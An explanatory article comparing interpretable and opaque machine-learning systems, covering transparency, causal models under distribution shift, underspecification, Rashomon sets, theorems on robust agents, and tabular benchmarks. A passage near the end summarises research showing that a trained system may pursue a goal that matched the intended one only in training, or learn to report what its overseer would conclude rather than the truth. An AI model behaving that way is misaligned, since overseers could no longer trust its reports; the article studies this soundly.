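# How interpretable and opaque AI systems compare in reliability and scientific understanding

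## What it means for a system's mechanism to be known

Computer systems differ in how well people understand the way they produce their results. A conventional weather model solves the equations of motion for the atmosphere, and the meteorologists who maintain it can say what each part of the program is for. A large neural network can forecast the weather for the same day, but nobody has worked out how its calculation produces the forecast. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and a training program has adjusted its constants, often millions or billions of them, until the outputs fit past examples. Both systems may forecast well, but people choosing between them usually want to know more than their average scores. They also care how each system will behave when conditions change, whether it helps with problems other than the one it was built for, and whether it will be worth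 more or less in twenty years.

An *understood system* is one whose designers or users know the mechanism that produces its outputs. An *opaque system* performs its task by a mechanism nobody has worked out, even if anyone can inspect every number inside it. Opacity depends on what people know, so it can change. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out the computation inside a trained network, which becomes an understood system to the extent that they succeed. Mixtures are also common, such as *hybrid models*, which combine known equations with learned components.

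A system's mechanism can be understood even if it is kept secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps to itself. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, is a black box only because it is proprietary. Experts designed it from surveys, and its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the company released it. COMPAS counts as understood because its designers can see how it works, even though judges cannot.

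*Interpretable model* is a narrower term for a model restricted in form, such as a short rule list or a sum of one-variable curves, so that a person can follow how it reaches an output. Rudin doubts that an all-purpose definition exists, because a restriction that helps readers in one field may be useless in another.

Even for a single model, "we know how it works" can mean several things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three senses of transparency:

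- *Simulatability*: a person can take the inputs and the model's constants and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
- *Decomposability*: each input, constant and calculation has a meaning of its own, as when one branch of a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure. For a linear model they can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep networks.

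A system can be transparent in one of these three senses and not in another. A linear model with thousands of inputs has a well-understood training procedure, but nobody can follow the whole model in their head, and Lipton points out that a compact neural network may be easier to follow. A decision tree can be enormous even though the path for any one patient is short. The meaning of a weight also depends on the model's other inputs. When a linear model predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Lipton adds that human experts are transparent in none of the three senses. A weather model built on physics is decomposable but far from simulatable, which is typical of large systems that people understand.

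### Readable, faithful to the causes, derived from principles

Lipton's three senses all concern the model. The *model mechanism* is how the model computes its answer, and the *world mechanism* is how the thing it predicts comes about. Knowing one is not enough to know the other. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, warned colleagues that when they fit an equation to data and draw conclusions from it, those conclusions are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism".

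People who call a model "understood" or "white-box" often conflate three claims: that a person can read it, that its form matches real-world causes, and that its designers derived it from known principles. Boos, Mälzer and colleagues distinguish the first claim from the third in *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models*. Hooke's law, which states that a spring stretches in proportion to the load, is both easy to read and derived from known principles, while a deep neural network is neither. A decision tree is readable, but its rules come from fitting data. The finite element method, which divides a machine part into small pieces and solves the equations of mechanics for all of them together, is based on known physics but quickly becomes too large for anyone to follow.

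Matthews (2000), in *Storks Deliver Babies (p = 0.008)*, found a highly significant correlation between stork populations and human births across Europe. The model is a straight line fitted to data from 17 countries, with the number of breeding pairs on one axis and births on the other, and it is easy to compute. In a replication in De Econometrist's *Do storks deliver babies?*, the number of storks is no longer a significant predictor once the regression includes each country's land area, because large countries have more storks and more births. By the definition above, the original regression is an understood system because we know how it calculates births from stork numbers, but that knowledge doesn't explain what causes births.

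A model can also be derived from known principles without being checkable by hand or accurate in form. Suppose an engineer simulates a steel bracket with a hundred thousand finite elements, each obeying Hooke's law, and then loads the bracket until the steel yields. The simulation still follows from textbook principles, but nobody can check it by hand, and its form no longer matches the metal's behavior because stress and strain stop being proportional past the yield point.

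It is harder to find a system that matches the causes without anyone having derived the match, and the nearest example is only a partial success. In 2013 experimenters filmed sports balls as they dropped each one twice from a bridge about 35 m high in Vancouver. In *Discovery of Physics from Data*, de Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019) gave the recorded heights to an algorithm that builds an equation of motion by picking a few terms from a library of powers and products of height and speed. When the algorithm treated each ball separately, most of the equations included a spurious dependence on height, and two left out air resistance. When it had to use the same terms for all the balls, it kept only a constant and a term proportional to speed, which represent gravity and drag.

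The method found the right causes without being given Newton's laws, but it got the details wrong. The constant for the baseball came out at 8.51 m/s² on one drop and 7.56 on the other, where gravity should give 9.8, and the speed term has the wrong sign, so the air appears to push the baseball downward. The method's success also came mostly from a piece of human knowledge, the requirement that all balls obey the same kind of equation. A large network might in principle contain the right causes in a form that nobody could read. Its mechanism would then match the real one, but nobody would know that without further tests.

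### Three questions, and a falling body

The comparison between understood and opaque systems depends on three questions. The first concerns *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use. Inputs that resemble the training data are *in-distribution*, and those that don't are *out-of-distribution*. Standard tests provide little evidence of how a model handles distribution shift because, as Lipton notes, researchers typically split one set of examples at random into training and test sets. The second question concerns *transfer*, which means using what was learned on one problem to solve another. The third concerns *accumulation of value*, or whether a method becomes more valuable over time as people correct it, extend it and combine it with other knowledge.

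A body falling from rest is a simple example for all three. Suppose someone has measured many drops of up to 2 seconds, with negligible air resistance, and stored the time and distance of each. A nearest-neighbour predictor finds the stored drop whose duration is closest to that of a new fall and returns its distance. It predicts well for falls of up to 2 seconds, and more drops make it better. For a 5-second fall, it returns the distance of a 2-second drop, 19.6 m, while the law of fall, h = gt²/2 with g = 9.81 m/s², gives 122.6 m.

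The predictor is not opaque, since anyone could run it by hand, but nothing in it represents the world mechanism. It is also cruder than a neural network, whose predictions past 2 seconds would depend on its *inductive bias*, the kind of rule a learning method tends to learn when several fit the data. The size of the predictor's error is therefore not a good guide to how large the errors of opaque systems typically are.

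The law's greatest advantage over the predictor is that it can be transferred to new settings. Changing one constant, g, to 1.62 m/s² makes it work on the Moon, where it gives 3.24 m for a 2-second fall and 20.25 m for a 5-second fall. The user does have to know that g depends on location and that the square of the time does not. The predictor has no constant to change, and without new drops on the Moon it returns 19.6 m for a 2-second fall there, about six times too much. It also returns 19.6 m for a 5-second lunar fall, which happens to be within 4% of the correct distance, so a test on that case alone would make the predictor look accurate.

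Now let a skydiver jump. As NASA's *Falling Object with Air Resistance* sets out, the net force on a body falling through air is its weight minus the drag, and drag grows with the square of the speed. The body accelerates until the two are equal and from then on falls at a constant terminal speed. With m for the mass and k for the combined effect of air density, frontal area and shape, the equation of motion is

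m dv/dt = mg − kv²

The terminal speed is V = √(mg/k). Nave, in *Freefall Velocity with Quadratic Drag*, integrates the equation once to get the speed and again to get the distance. From rest, the results are v = V tanh(gt/V) and

d = (V²/g) ln cosh(gt/V)

A calculus exercise from Pearson uses the same formula, written with m and k, for a jumper who leaps off a cliff. For a skydiver with a terminal speed of 55 m/s the distances are:

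| Time | Law without drag | Law with drag | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 19.6 m | 19.2 m | 19.6 m |
| 5 s | 122.6 m | 109.2 m | 19.6 m |
| 10 s | 490.5 m | 344.8 m | 19.6 m |
| 20 s | 1,962 m | about 886 m | 19.6 m |

At 20 seconds the simple law is too high by a factor of 2.2, and the predictor is too low by a factor of 45. At 2 seconds the two formulas differ by 40 cm, less than the half-metre uncertainty in the height of the Vancouver bridge. So a law that had passed every test on short drops could still be badly wrong on a long one.

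The law's stated assumption protects the user. *The Velocity of Fall in a Medium*, an IMSS page on Galileo's manuscripts, quotes his condition for the claim that all bodies fall equally fast, which is that the medium "offers no resistance to the speed of the motion". A skydiver in a 55 m/s wind clearly violates this condition. A careful user of the predictor also has some warning, because 20 seconds is far outside the stored range. But a range check flags a long fall on the airless Moon, where the law holds, and passes a one-second fall of a feather in a room, where it does not. The assumption classifies both cases correctly. However, it doesn't indicate how large the error will be, which requires the drag equation, and it covers only the complications that someone thought to write down.

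Physicists could build on the old law instead of starting again, because the formula with drag reduces to it when the fall is short or the air is thin. The new formula also depends on conditions, such as a constant drag coefficient. de Silva and colleagues explain that a ball's coefficient varies with speed and decreases steeply once the flow around the ball turns turbulent, which is why golf balls have dimples. Data from more drops can improve the predictor too, but drops on Earth don't improve its predictions for the Moon. This comparison favors the law because the world mechanism of falling fits on one line.

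### Breiman's claim and Rudin's

Most of what doctors, courts and businesses want to predict has no such line. Breiman argued that in such cases statisticians should treat nature's mechanism as unknown, look for any algorithm that predicts well, and judge it by its accuracy on data not used to fit it. He estimated that 98% of statisticians instead began by assuming a form for the mechanism, usually a linear or logistic regression, and then estimated its constants.

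One of Breiman's examples is a set of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 measurements each. Predicting that every patient survives is wrong for 20.6% of them. Logistic regression, which doctors like because they can interpret it, was wrong for 17.4%, and a random forest, a vote among many decision trees grown with deliberate random variation, was wrong for 12.3%. Two measurements that ranked low in the regression ranked as important in the forest, and a regression on just one of these had an error of 15.7%, lower than the regression on all 19. Breiman concluded that an accurate black box can give better information about the world than a readable model that predicts poorly. A separate problem with readable models is that many different ones may fit the same data equally well. Breiman graded forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability, and advised aiming for accuracy first and trying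 to understand it afterwards.

The gap between 17.4% and 12.3% is about eight patients, so this one dataset is weak evidence. The test patients also came from the same pool as the training patients. Breiman acknowledged that the theory behind algorithmic modelling makes one assumption, that the data are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician David Cox objected that prediction often concerns quite different conditions, such as the future course of the vCJD epidemic in Britain, and becomes increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed on that point, and accepted elsewhere in his reply that an algorithm accurate in one context needs new data to stay accurate in another.

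Rudin disputes that accuracy and interpretability conflict. She argues that simple and complicated methods usually perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared variables. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. Her best-known example is a rule list that a learning algorithm produced from Florida records. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses 130 or more factors.

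That result is stronger evidence against secrecy than against neural networks, since COMPAS is not a product of machine learning and, according to Rudin, is not too complicated to understand. Like the stork regression, the rule list is readable, but it only sorts people by risk and does not explain why they are arrested. Rudin bases her broader claim on experience in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where she had not yet found a high-stakes decision that needed a complete black box. She grants that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that interpretable models can take far more work to build. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

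## What theory predicts about changed conditions

An interpretable model that matches a black box on a standard test, as Rudin's proposal requires, may still perform better or worse than the black box in another hospital or decade. Theory gives some reasons to expect models that represent causes to do better under changed conditions. These reasons depend on assumptions about how the world changes, and several apply equally to opaque systems.

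### Reusing the parts that stay the same

When conditions change, often only one cause changes at a time. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of high and low stations, so their joint statistics of altitude and temperature differ. But the expected temperature at a given altitude is nearly the same in both, because it depends on physics. A model that stores the mix of altitudes separately from the effect of altitude on temperature needs only a new mix of altitudes to move from Austria to Switzerland. A model that predicts altitude from temperature has no part that carries over unchanged.

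Schölkopf and colleagues call the general principle *independent causal mechanisms*. Each variable is produced from its causes by a separate module, and changing one module leaves the others unchanged. Their *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis is that small changes in the data usually come from changes in only a few modules. This is an empirical claim that could fail in a given case. For example, a hospital that merges with another may get new patients, equipment and record-keeping in the same month.

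When conditions change, a model with separate modules may need only one of them updated. Suppose a clinical sign appears in 80% of people with an illness and 10% of people without it. At hospital A, half of the patients are ill. Out of 1,000 patients, 400 ill ones and 50 healthy ones have the sign, so a patient with the sign has a 400/450, or 89%, chance of being ill. At hospital B, the sign appears at the same rates in ill and healthy people, but only 5% of patients are ill. Out of 1,000 patients there, 40 ill ones and 95 healthy ones have the sign, so the chance falls to 40/135, or 30%.

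A predictor fitted to hospital A's records will still give 89% at hospital B. A model with separate parts stores the share of patients who are ill, p, and the two rates at which the sign appears, and combines them with Bayes' rule:

P(ill | sign) = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p))

Changing p from 0.5 to 0.05 gives the correct 30%. The same change corrects the prediction for patients without the sign, which falls from 18% to 1.2%.

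However, a user can make the same correction to an opaque predictor's output. A chance of 89% is the same as odds of 8 to 1. The odds that a random patient is ill are 1 to 1 at hospital A and 1 to 19 at hospital B, so the user divides the predictor's odds by 19 and gets 8 to 19, or a 30% chance. This works for a neural network as well as for a formula, as long as the network's probabilities were accurate at hospital A and the user knows that only the share of ill patients has changed. In this example, the benefit comes from knowing what changed between the hospitals, and being able to read the predictor adds nothing.

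The user can't always get that knowledge from the new data. At hospital B, 13.5% of patients have the sign. The records would show the same percentage at a hospital C where half of the patients are ill, as at A, but the staff record only three in ten of the signs that are present. At hospital C, patients with a recorded sign still have an 89% chance of being ill, so dividing the odds by 19 would make a correct prediction wrong. Instead, the predicted chance of illness for patients without a recorded sign should rise from 18% to 44%.

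Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a general theory of this problem, which they call *transportability*. Suppose researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know how well the treatment would work in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can reweight the Los Angeles results by New York's ages:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

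Here y is the outcome, do(x) means that experimenters assign treatment x, z is the age group, the sum runs over all age groups, and the star marks New York. Now suppose the researchers didn't record age, and z is instead language proficiency, which is correlated with age but doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome. Proficiency could differ between the cities for two reasons, and the recorded data can look identical in both cases. If it differs only because New Yorkers learn the language younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting would distort it. If it differs because New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting.

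Pearl and Bareinboim's solution is to draw a graph of the causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between the populations. A set of algebraic rules then determines whether the result can transfer and what researchers need to measure in the new population. If every mechanism is marked, researchers can't use the trial to draw conclusions about New York. Scientists have to use their knowledge of the subject to decide which mechanisms to mark, and Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this takes more knowledge than drawing the graph for one population. They compare their approach to standardization, a reweighting method that demographers have used for a century, and argue that standardization doesn't explain why anyone should expect the age-specific effects to be constant.

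Causal structure can also make retraining faster. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) finds that a causal model adapts many times faster than a non-causal one when the shift affects the cause, as it does at hospital B. But the right structure isn't enough for accurate predictions. In *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), even a planner that had the true causal graph fell far short of the best achievable result, because it still had to estimate each mechanism from noisy observations. In the same experiments, a transformer, a type of neural network, was weak mainly at extrapolating. It violated a safety limit 15.6% of the time when the unsafe values lay outside its training range and 2.0% when they lay inside it. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) reports that a correct causal graph had no direct effect on out-of-distribution error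 when the models could observe everything, but helped when they could observe only part of their surroundings.

### No method is best on every problem

Sparse mechanism shift is an assumption about what the world is like. Every learning method depends on some assumption of this kind, as David Wolpert proved in the 1990s in what people now call the *no-free-lunch theorem*.

To see why this holds, suppose three yes-or-no symptoms describe a patient, so there are eight possible patients, and a method has seen the correct diagnosis for six of them. The other two can be ill or healthy in four combinations. Whatever the method predicts for these two, both predictions are right in one combination, exactly one is right in two combinations, and neither is right in the fourth. If all four combinations are equally likely, the method gets half of the unseen cases right on average, no better than tossing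 a coin. The same holds for any number of symptoms and any method, including rule lists and neural networks.

The theorem implies that a method can outperform others only if its inductive bias suits the problem. Some methods can still be better in practice, because the theorem gives a random scatter of diagnoses as much weight as an orderly rule, and real illnesses are more orderly than that. Being understood is no advantage in itself by this standard, but the designers of an understood system can often write down its assumptions, as Galileo did when he assumed a medium without resistance. Researchers mostly have to discover a neural network's bias by testing it.

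### Equal test scores, different behavior

Training data often don't determine which rule a method learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different predictors that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. To see whether such predictors differ, they used *stress tests*, evaluations on inputs chosen to probe a particular kind of change.

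Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and other arbitrary details. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images barely predicted its score on the corrupted ones. In a similar experiment with ten classifiers of retinal photographs, two had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth.

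The copies differ little compared with the drop in accuracy they all share, from 76% to 20%, so picking the best seed would recover very little. A larger network pretrained on about 300 million images still got 55.5% on the pixelated images, so more data and a bigger model made far more difference there than the seed did. But its copies also varied more on corrupted images than on ordinary ones.

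Underspecification also affects models that people understand. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate this with the standard epidemic equations, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so people can estimate only this difference from the case counts. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. These two versions fit the early weeks equally well, but under the equations, the share of people infected at the peak is 30% in the first and 4.5% in the second. In D'Amour and colleagues' own simulation, forecasts with the same early fit had peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, even though the simulated epidemic followed the equations exactly.

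Understanding helps researchers here by letting them identify which measurements are missing and work out how to get them. An epidemiologist can see from the formula that β and D are the problem, and can estimate D from studies of how long patients carry the virus and β from surveys of how often people meet. Nobody can identify the missing measurement by examining 50 copies of ResNet-50.

Readability alone gives less protection against changed conditions. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear scores that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. The scores used different variants, since many are so closely correlated that one can substitute for another. The scores had similar accuracy for British people in a large UK database, but their accuracy varied much more for people whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the scores' accuracy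 in the two groups was only 0.135. Each score is a simple weighted sum, but its weights don't show which variants affect eye pressure and which are only correlated with variants that do.

### The Rashomon-set argument

Having many equally good models is a problem for reliability, but it may help people who want a readable one. Breiman named this abundance after *Rashomon*, a film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the *Rashomon set* of a dataset as all the models whose training error is within a tolerance θ of the best one:

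R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }

F is the collection of models under consideration, and L(f) is the average error of model f on the training data. If the best model is wrong 12% of the time and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that is wrong at most 13% of the time.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues that a large Rashomon set should contain a simple model. It treats models as points in a space, with similar models close together, and assumes that every complicated model has a simple one within some distance r. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of radius r, then the model at the center has a simple neighbor inside the ball. That neighbor is also in the Rashomon set, so it is almost as accurate as the best model.

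The argument therefore requires a large Rashomon set and simple models that are nearly as accurate as the complicated ones. To judge the size of the set, *Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests running several very different algorithms, such as logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. If they all perform similarly, the set is probably large. The argument plausibly applies to patient records and credit histories with well-chosen variables. It probably doesn't apply to recognizing a dog from raw pixels, because no short formula based on the brightness of individual pixels comes near the accuracy of a good network.

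Even when the argument works, its conclusion falls short of what a hospital would want in three ways. "Simple" means only that the model belongs to a smaller mathematical class, so a doctor may still be unable to follow it. Proving that a simple model exists also doesn't provide a way to find it, and Semenova and colleagues point out that searching for the best rule list or decision tree can be computationally intractable. The most important problem here is that the argument assumes data drawn independently from a single distribution. It therefore doesn't show that a simple model that matches the best one at hospital A will also do so at hospital B. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks perform almost equally well on ordinary images, but this doesn't predict how well each handles pixelated ones. If one of the nearly tied models is readable, a doctor can at least reject it for relying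 on something that is likely to change.

### What a robust system must have learned

If causes matter so much under shift, an opaque system that copes well with many shifts must have learned something about causes. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a formal version of this intuition in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. In their theorem, an *agent* is any system that makes a choice and gets a score for it, so a diagnostic program counts. The agent's *regret* is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible one. A *shift* is an outside intervention on one or more variables in the environment, or a random mixture of such interventions.

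Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret under all these shifts, its choices alone determine the complete causal graph of everything that affects its score, along with the probabilities. If the regret is small but not zero, the choices determine an approximate causal model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with a good causal model can work out good choices under these shifts.

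The hospital example shows how a program's choices can reveal causes. Suppose a program labels patients ill or healthy, both kinds of mistake cost the same, and its labels are always the best possible. An investigator tells the program that an outside influence has set the share of patients who are ill, and varies that share. For patients with the sign, the label switches from healthy to ill when the share passes 1 in 9, so the sign must be 8 times as common among the ill. For patients without the sign, the label switches at 9 in 11, so the absence of the sign must be 4.5 times as common among the healthy. Both results hold only if 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy patients have the sign. The switches also show the direction of causation, because if the sign caused the illness, an outside influence that set who was ill would break the link between them, and both labels would switch at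 50%. The investigator has therefore recovered the hospital's causal model without looking inside the program. The general proof also works by mixing interventions and finding the point where the best choice changes.

The theorem has demanding assumptions, and later work has relaxed or questioned several of them:

- *The agent copes with shifts in every relevant variable.* No practical test could establish this. A system without a causal model must fail under some shift, but possibly one that never happens. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned less complete causal knowledge.
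- *The agent is told what has shifted.* *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, an online commentary, objects that real agents have to find this out through their senses. One of the theorem's authors replied that coping with an unannounced shift is strictly harder, so it requires at least as much knowledge. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption and studies agents that observe only their own history.
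- *The agent's choice doesn't affect the environment.* This is true of a diagnosis but not of a treatment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version for agents whose actions do affect it.
- *The agent's goal is known and fixed.* Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a paper that Richens and Everitt co-wrote, point out that a trained agent may instead pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

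A related theorem concerns new goals in a fixed environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals with many steps must have learned to predict what its actions do. If an action leads to some result with probability P, the agent's choices determine P to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For an even chance and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 with 51-step goals and 0.03 with 501-step goals. Agents that care only about the next step need no such knowledge. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gets a similar result for agents that do well on average instead of in every case and that sometimes choose at random. He also shows a limit: the choices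 reveal what an action would do, but generally not what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

So a system that stays reliable under a wide enough range of changes must contain causal information, whether or not its designers put it there. This counts against both the view that opaque systems can only learn surface correlations and the hope of getting robustness without learning about causes.

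The information may still be in a form that nobody can read. *An Illustrated Summary* points out that the theorem is about behavior and doesn't show that the agent consults an internal causal model. A huge table listing the best response to every shift would also satisfy the theorem. The recovered model also depends on which variables the investigator chooses. Someone who asks about sodium intake and blood pressure will get a different causal graph than someone who asks the same system about diet and life expectancy.

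Richens and Everitt are more optimistic, suggesting that people can always extract an interpretable causal model from a sufficiently robust controller. This would avoid the situation with AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts protein structures accurately but, according to a study they cite, has not improved understanding of how proteins fold. However, their method extracts the world mechanism and leaves the model mechanism as obscure as before. It also requires a list of the relevant variables and the system's responses to a great many interventions on them. That is feasible for one sign and one illness, but nobody has such a list for a network that reads retinal photographs.

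Asking a system what it knows is not a dependable way to find out. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that gives feedback only on a system's behavior can guarantee honest answers, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The proof applies when the people or programs giving the feedback would make mistakes in some situation outside training, and the method has no other way to favor honest systems over equally capable ones. In one of their examples, an engineer trains a system to judge whether code is correct. The system may learn to report whether the code works, or to predict what the engineer would conclude. Both strategies score perfectly in training, and they give different answers only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The result leaves open whether training methods that examine a system's internals could do better.

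## Benchmark comparisons on tables of data

Rudin's claim that readable models are usually as accurate as opaque ones is easiest to test on tables, where each row is a patient, a house or a loan and each column is one measurement. The Rashomon-set argument is a reason to expect the two kinds of model to perform almost equally on such data, but it doesn't show how often they do. Researchers have tried to estimate this by training many kinds of model on the same tables.

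### How the readable models work

Many of the strongest readable models are *generalized additive models*, which give each column its own curve and add up the results. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) gives the formula:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here y is the prediction, β₀ is a constant, x₁ to xₙ are the columns, and each f is a curve fitted to the data. Suppose a model of house prices has a β₀ of $300,000. To price a 50-year-old house of 120 m², a person reads off +$40,000 at 120 on the floor-area curve and −$15,000 at 50 on the age curve. The prediction is $325,000, and the person can see how much each column contributed. For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum usually gives the logarithm of the odds. As with the storks, the curves describe only the model mechanism, so a rise in the floor-area curve doesn't show that building an extension would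 raise the price by the same amount.

An additive model that sums one curve per column can't represent a drug that helps young patients and harms old ones, because it gives the drug the same effect at every age. Designers therefore often add terms for pairs of columns, which a reader can inspect as heat maps. These models still lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many columns.

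The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) is an additive model that gets its curves from *boosting*, which trains many small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Standard boosted-tree programs such as LightGBM and XGBoost let a tree combine several columns, and nobody can follow the hundreds of trees that result. In an EBM, each tree for a curve uses only one column, so all the trees for that column add up to a single curve. *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced a widely used version of the EBM, found it comparable in accuracy to random forests and XGBoost.

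A program that builds *optimal sparse decision trees* searches all the small trees for the best one, skipping any group that provably can't contain a better tree than it has already found. An ordinary tree-building program chooses the best first question, then the best next question on each branch, without revisiting earlier choices. *Symbolic regression* searches for a short mathematical expression that fits the data. Given the times and distances of short drops, for example, it might find that the distance is 4.9t².

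### How much accuracy readability costs

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven standard models on twenty tables. They tuned all the models extensively, over 68,500 runs, and found "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. Two of the standard models, a decision tree and linear or logistic regression, were also interpretable. The result refutes the idea that only black boxes can be accurate, but interpretable models could still be slightly less accurate on average.

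That loss in performance appeared in a comparison on 90 tables with yes-or-no outcomes. Researchers compared black boxes, such as random forests and neural networks, with readable models (decision trees, rule sets and logistic regressions) of at most seven elements each. The best black box beat the best readable model on 69% of the tables. The gap was small on most tables and very large on a few, and on a few others the readable model was far ahead. Black boxes tended to have a larger advantage where no straight boundary separated the two outcomes. The limit of seven elements is strict, and the comparison left out additive models, so it probably overstates the performance lost by using the best readable model.

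*TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark, compares EBMs with strong opaque models using Elo ratings, which depend on how often one model beats another. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that a random forest with default settings is rated 1000 and that a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of about 91%. In the 2025 results, the best version of EBM scored 1292, LightGBM 1532 and a neural network called RealMLP 1569. At those ratings, LightGBM should beat EBM about 80% of the time. But even an untuned EBM, at 1202, should beat an untuned random forest, the method Breiman graded A+ for prediction, about 75% of the time.

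Elo ratings are based on how often a model wins, not by how much. On average, EBM was 14.4% worse than the best model for each dataset, and LightGBM was 8.3% worse. If the error rate is around 10%, the gap between them is little more than half a percentage point. A difference that small might matter to a lender with millions of customers, but it would be hard to detect in a clinic with 200 patients.

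### Tabular foundation models

The strongest opaque models have since improved a lot. *Tabular foundation models* are large networks that learn from a huge number of tables and then make predictions for a new table without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes one that learned entirely from artificial tables. A user gives it the rows with known outcomes and the new rows, and it returns all the predictions in a single pass. TabPFN-3 can handle a million rows, up from 1,000 for the first TabPFN.

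When TabPFN-3 predicts a category, its last step resembles the nearest-neighbour predictor for falling bodies. It averages the outcomes of the known rows, giving more weight to those most similar to the new row. Prior Labs designed that step, but the network learned what counts as similar. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), researchers still understand very little about how such models compute their predictions.

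*TabAbax* (2026) gives a November 2026 leaderboard of 99 methods on 51 datasets. TabPFN-3 scores 1626, its successor TabPFN-3.5 scores 1859, and the leader, Kumo-Tabular, scores 1957 and wins 95% of its comparisons. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a similar score of 1866 for TabPFN-3.5 and a higher one for its "Thinking" version. Kumo-Tabular's score is 665 points above EBM's 2025 score, which would mean that Kumo-Tabular beats EBM 98% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, because ratings from leaderboards with different competitors aren't strictly comparable. It still suggests that the rough equality Rudin described in 2018 is a weaker rule of thumb against the best opaque models of 2026.

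The foundation models don't do best on every dataset. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost outperformed TabPFN-3 on two collections of intensive-care records, scoring 0.819 against 0.792 on one and 0.792 against 0.759 on the other, but did worse on diabetes and heart disease data. XGBoost is also opaque, so these results don't show an advantage for interpretable models.

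All these results depend on the columns already being meaningful. In a table of houses, for example, people have chosen to record floor area and age because they considered them useful. Images, audio and raw text have no such preselected features, so the small gaps on tables are not evidence that interpretable models could nearly match opaque ones on those kinds of data.

### Which readable model suits which data

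Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared only readable methods, nine for numerical outcomes and seven for yes-or-no outcomes. They used 216 real-world tables and more than 700,000 training runs. For numerical outcomes, EBM ranked first, and its lead over symbolic regression was not statistically significant in a direct comparison. The ranking also depended on the data:

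- *Strongly curved relationships*: symbolic regression did especially well and linear models did badly.
- *Nearly straight-line relationships*: decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods fell behind.
- *Few rows*: symbolic regression was strong. It lost ground on larger tables, probably because its preference for short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns.
- *Many columns for the number of rows*: LASSO, a linear regression that drops unhelpful columns, improved its position, and nearest-neighbour methods suffered.
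- *One column closely tied to the outcome*: all the methods performed about equally well.

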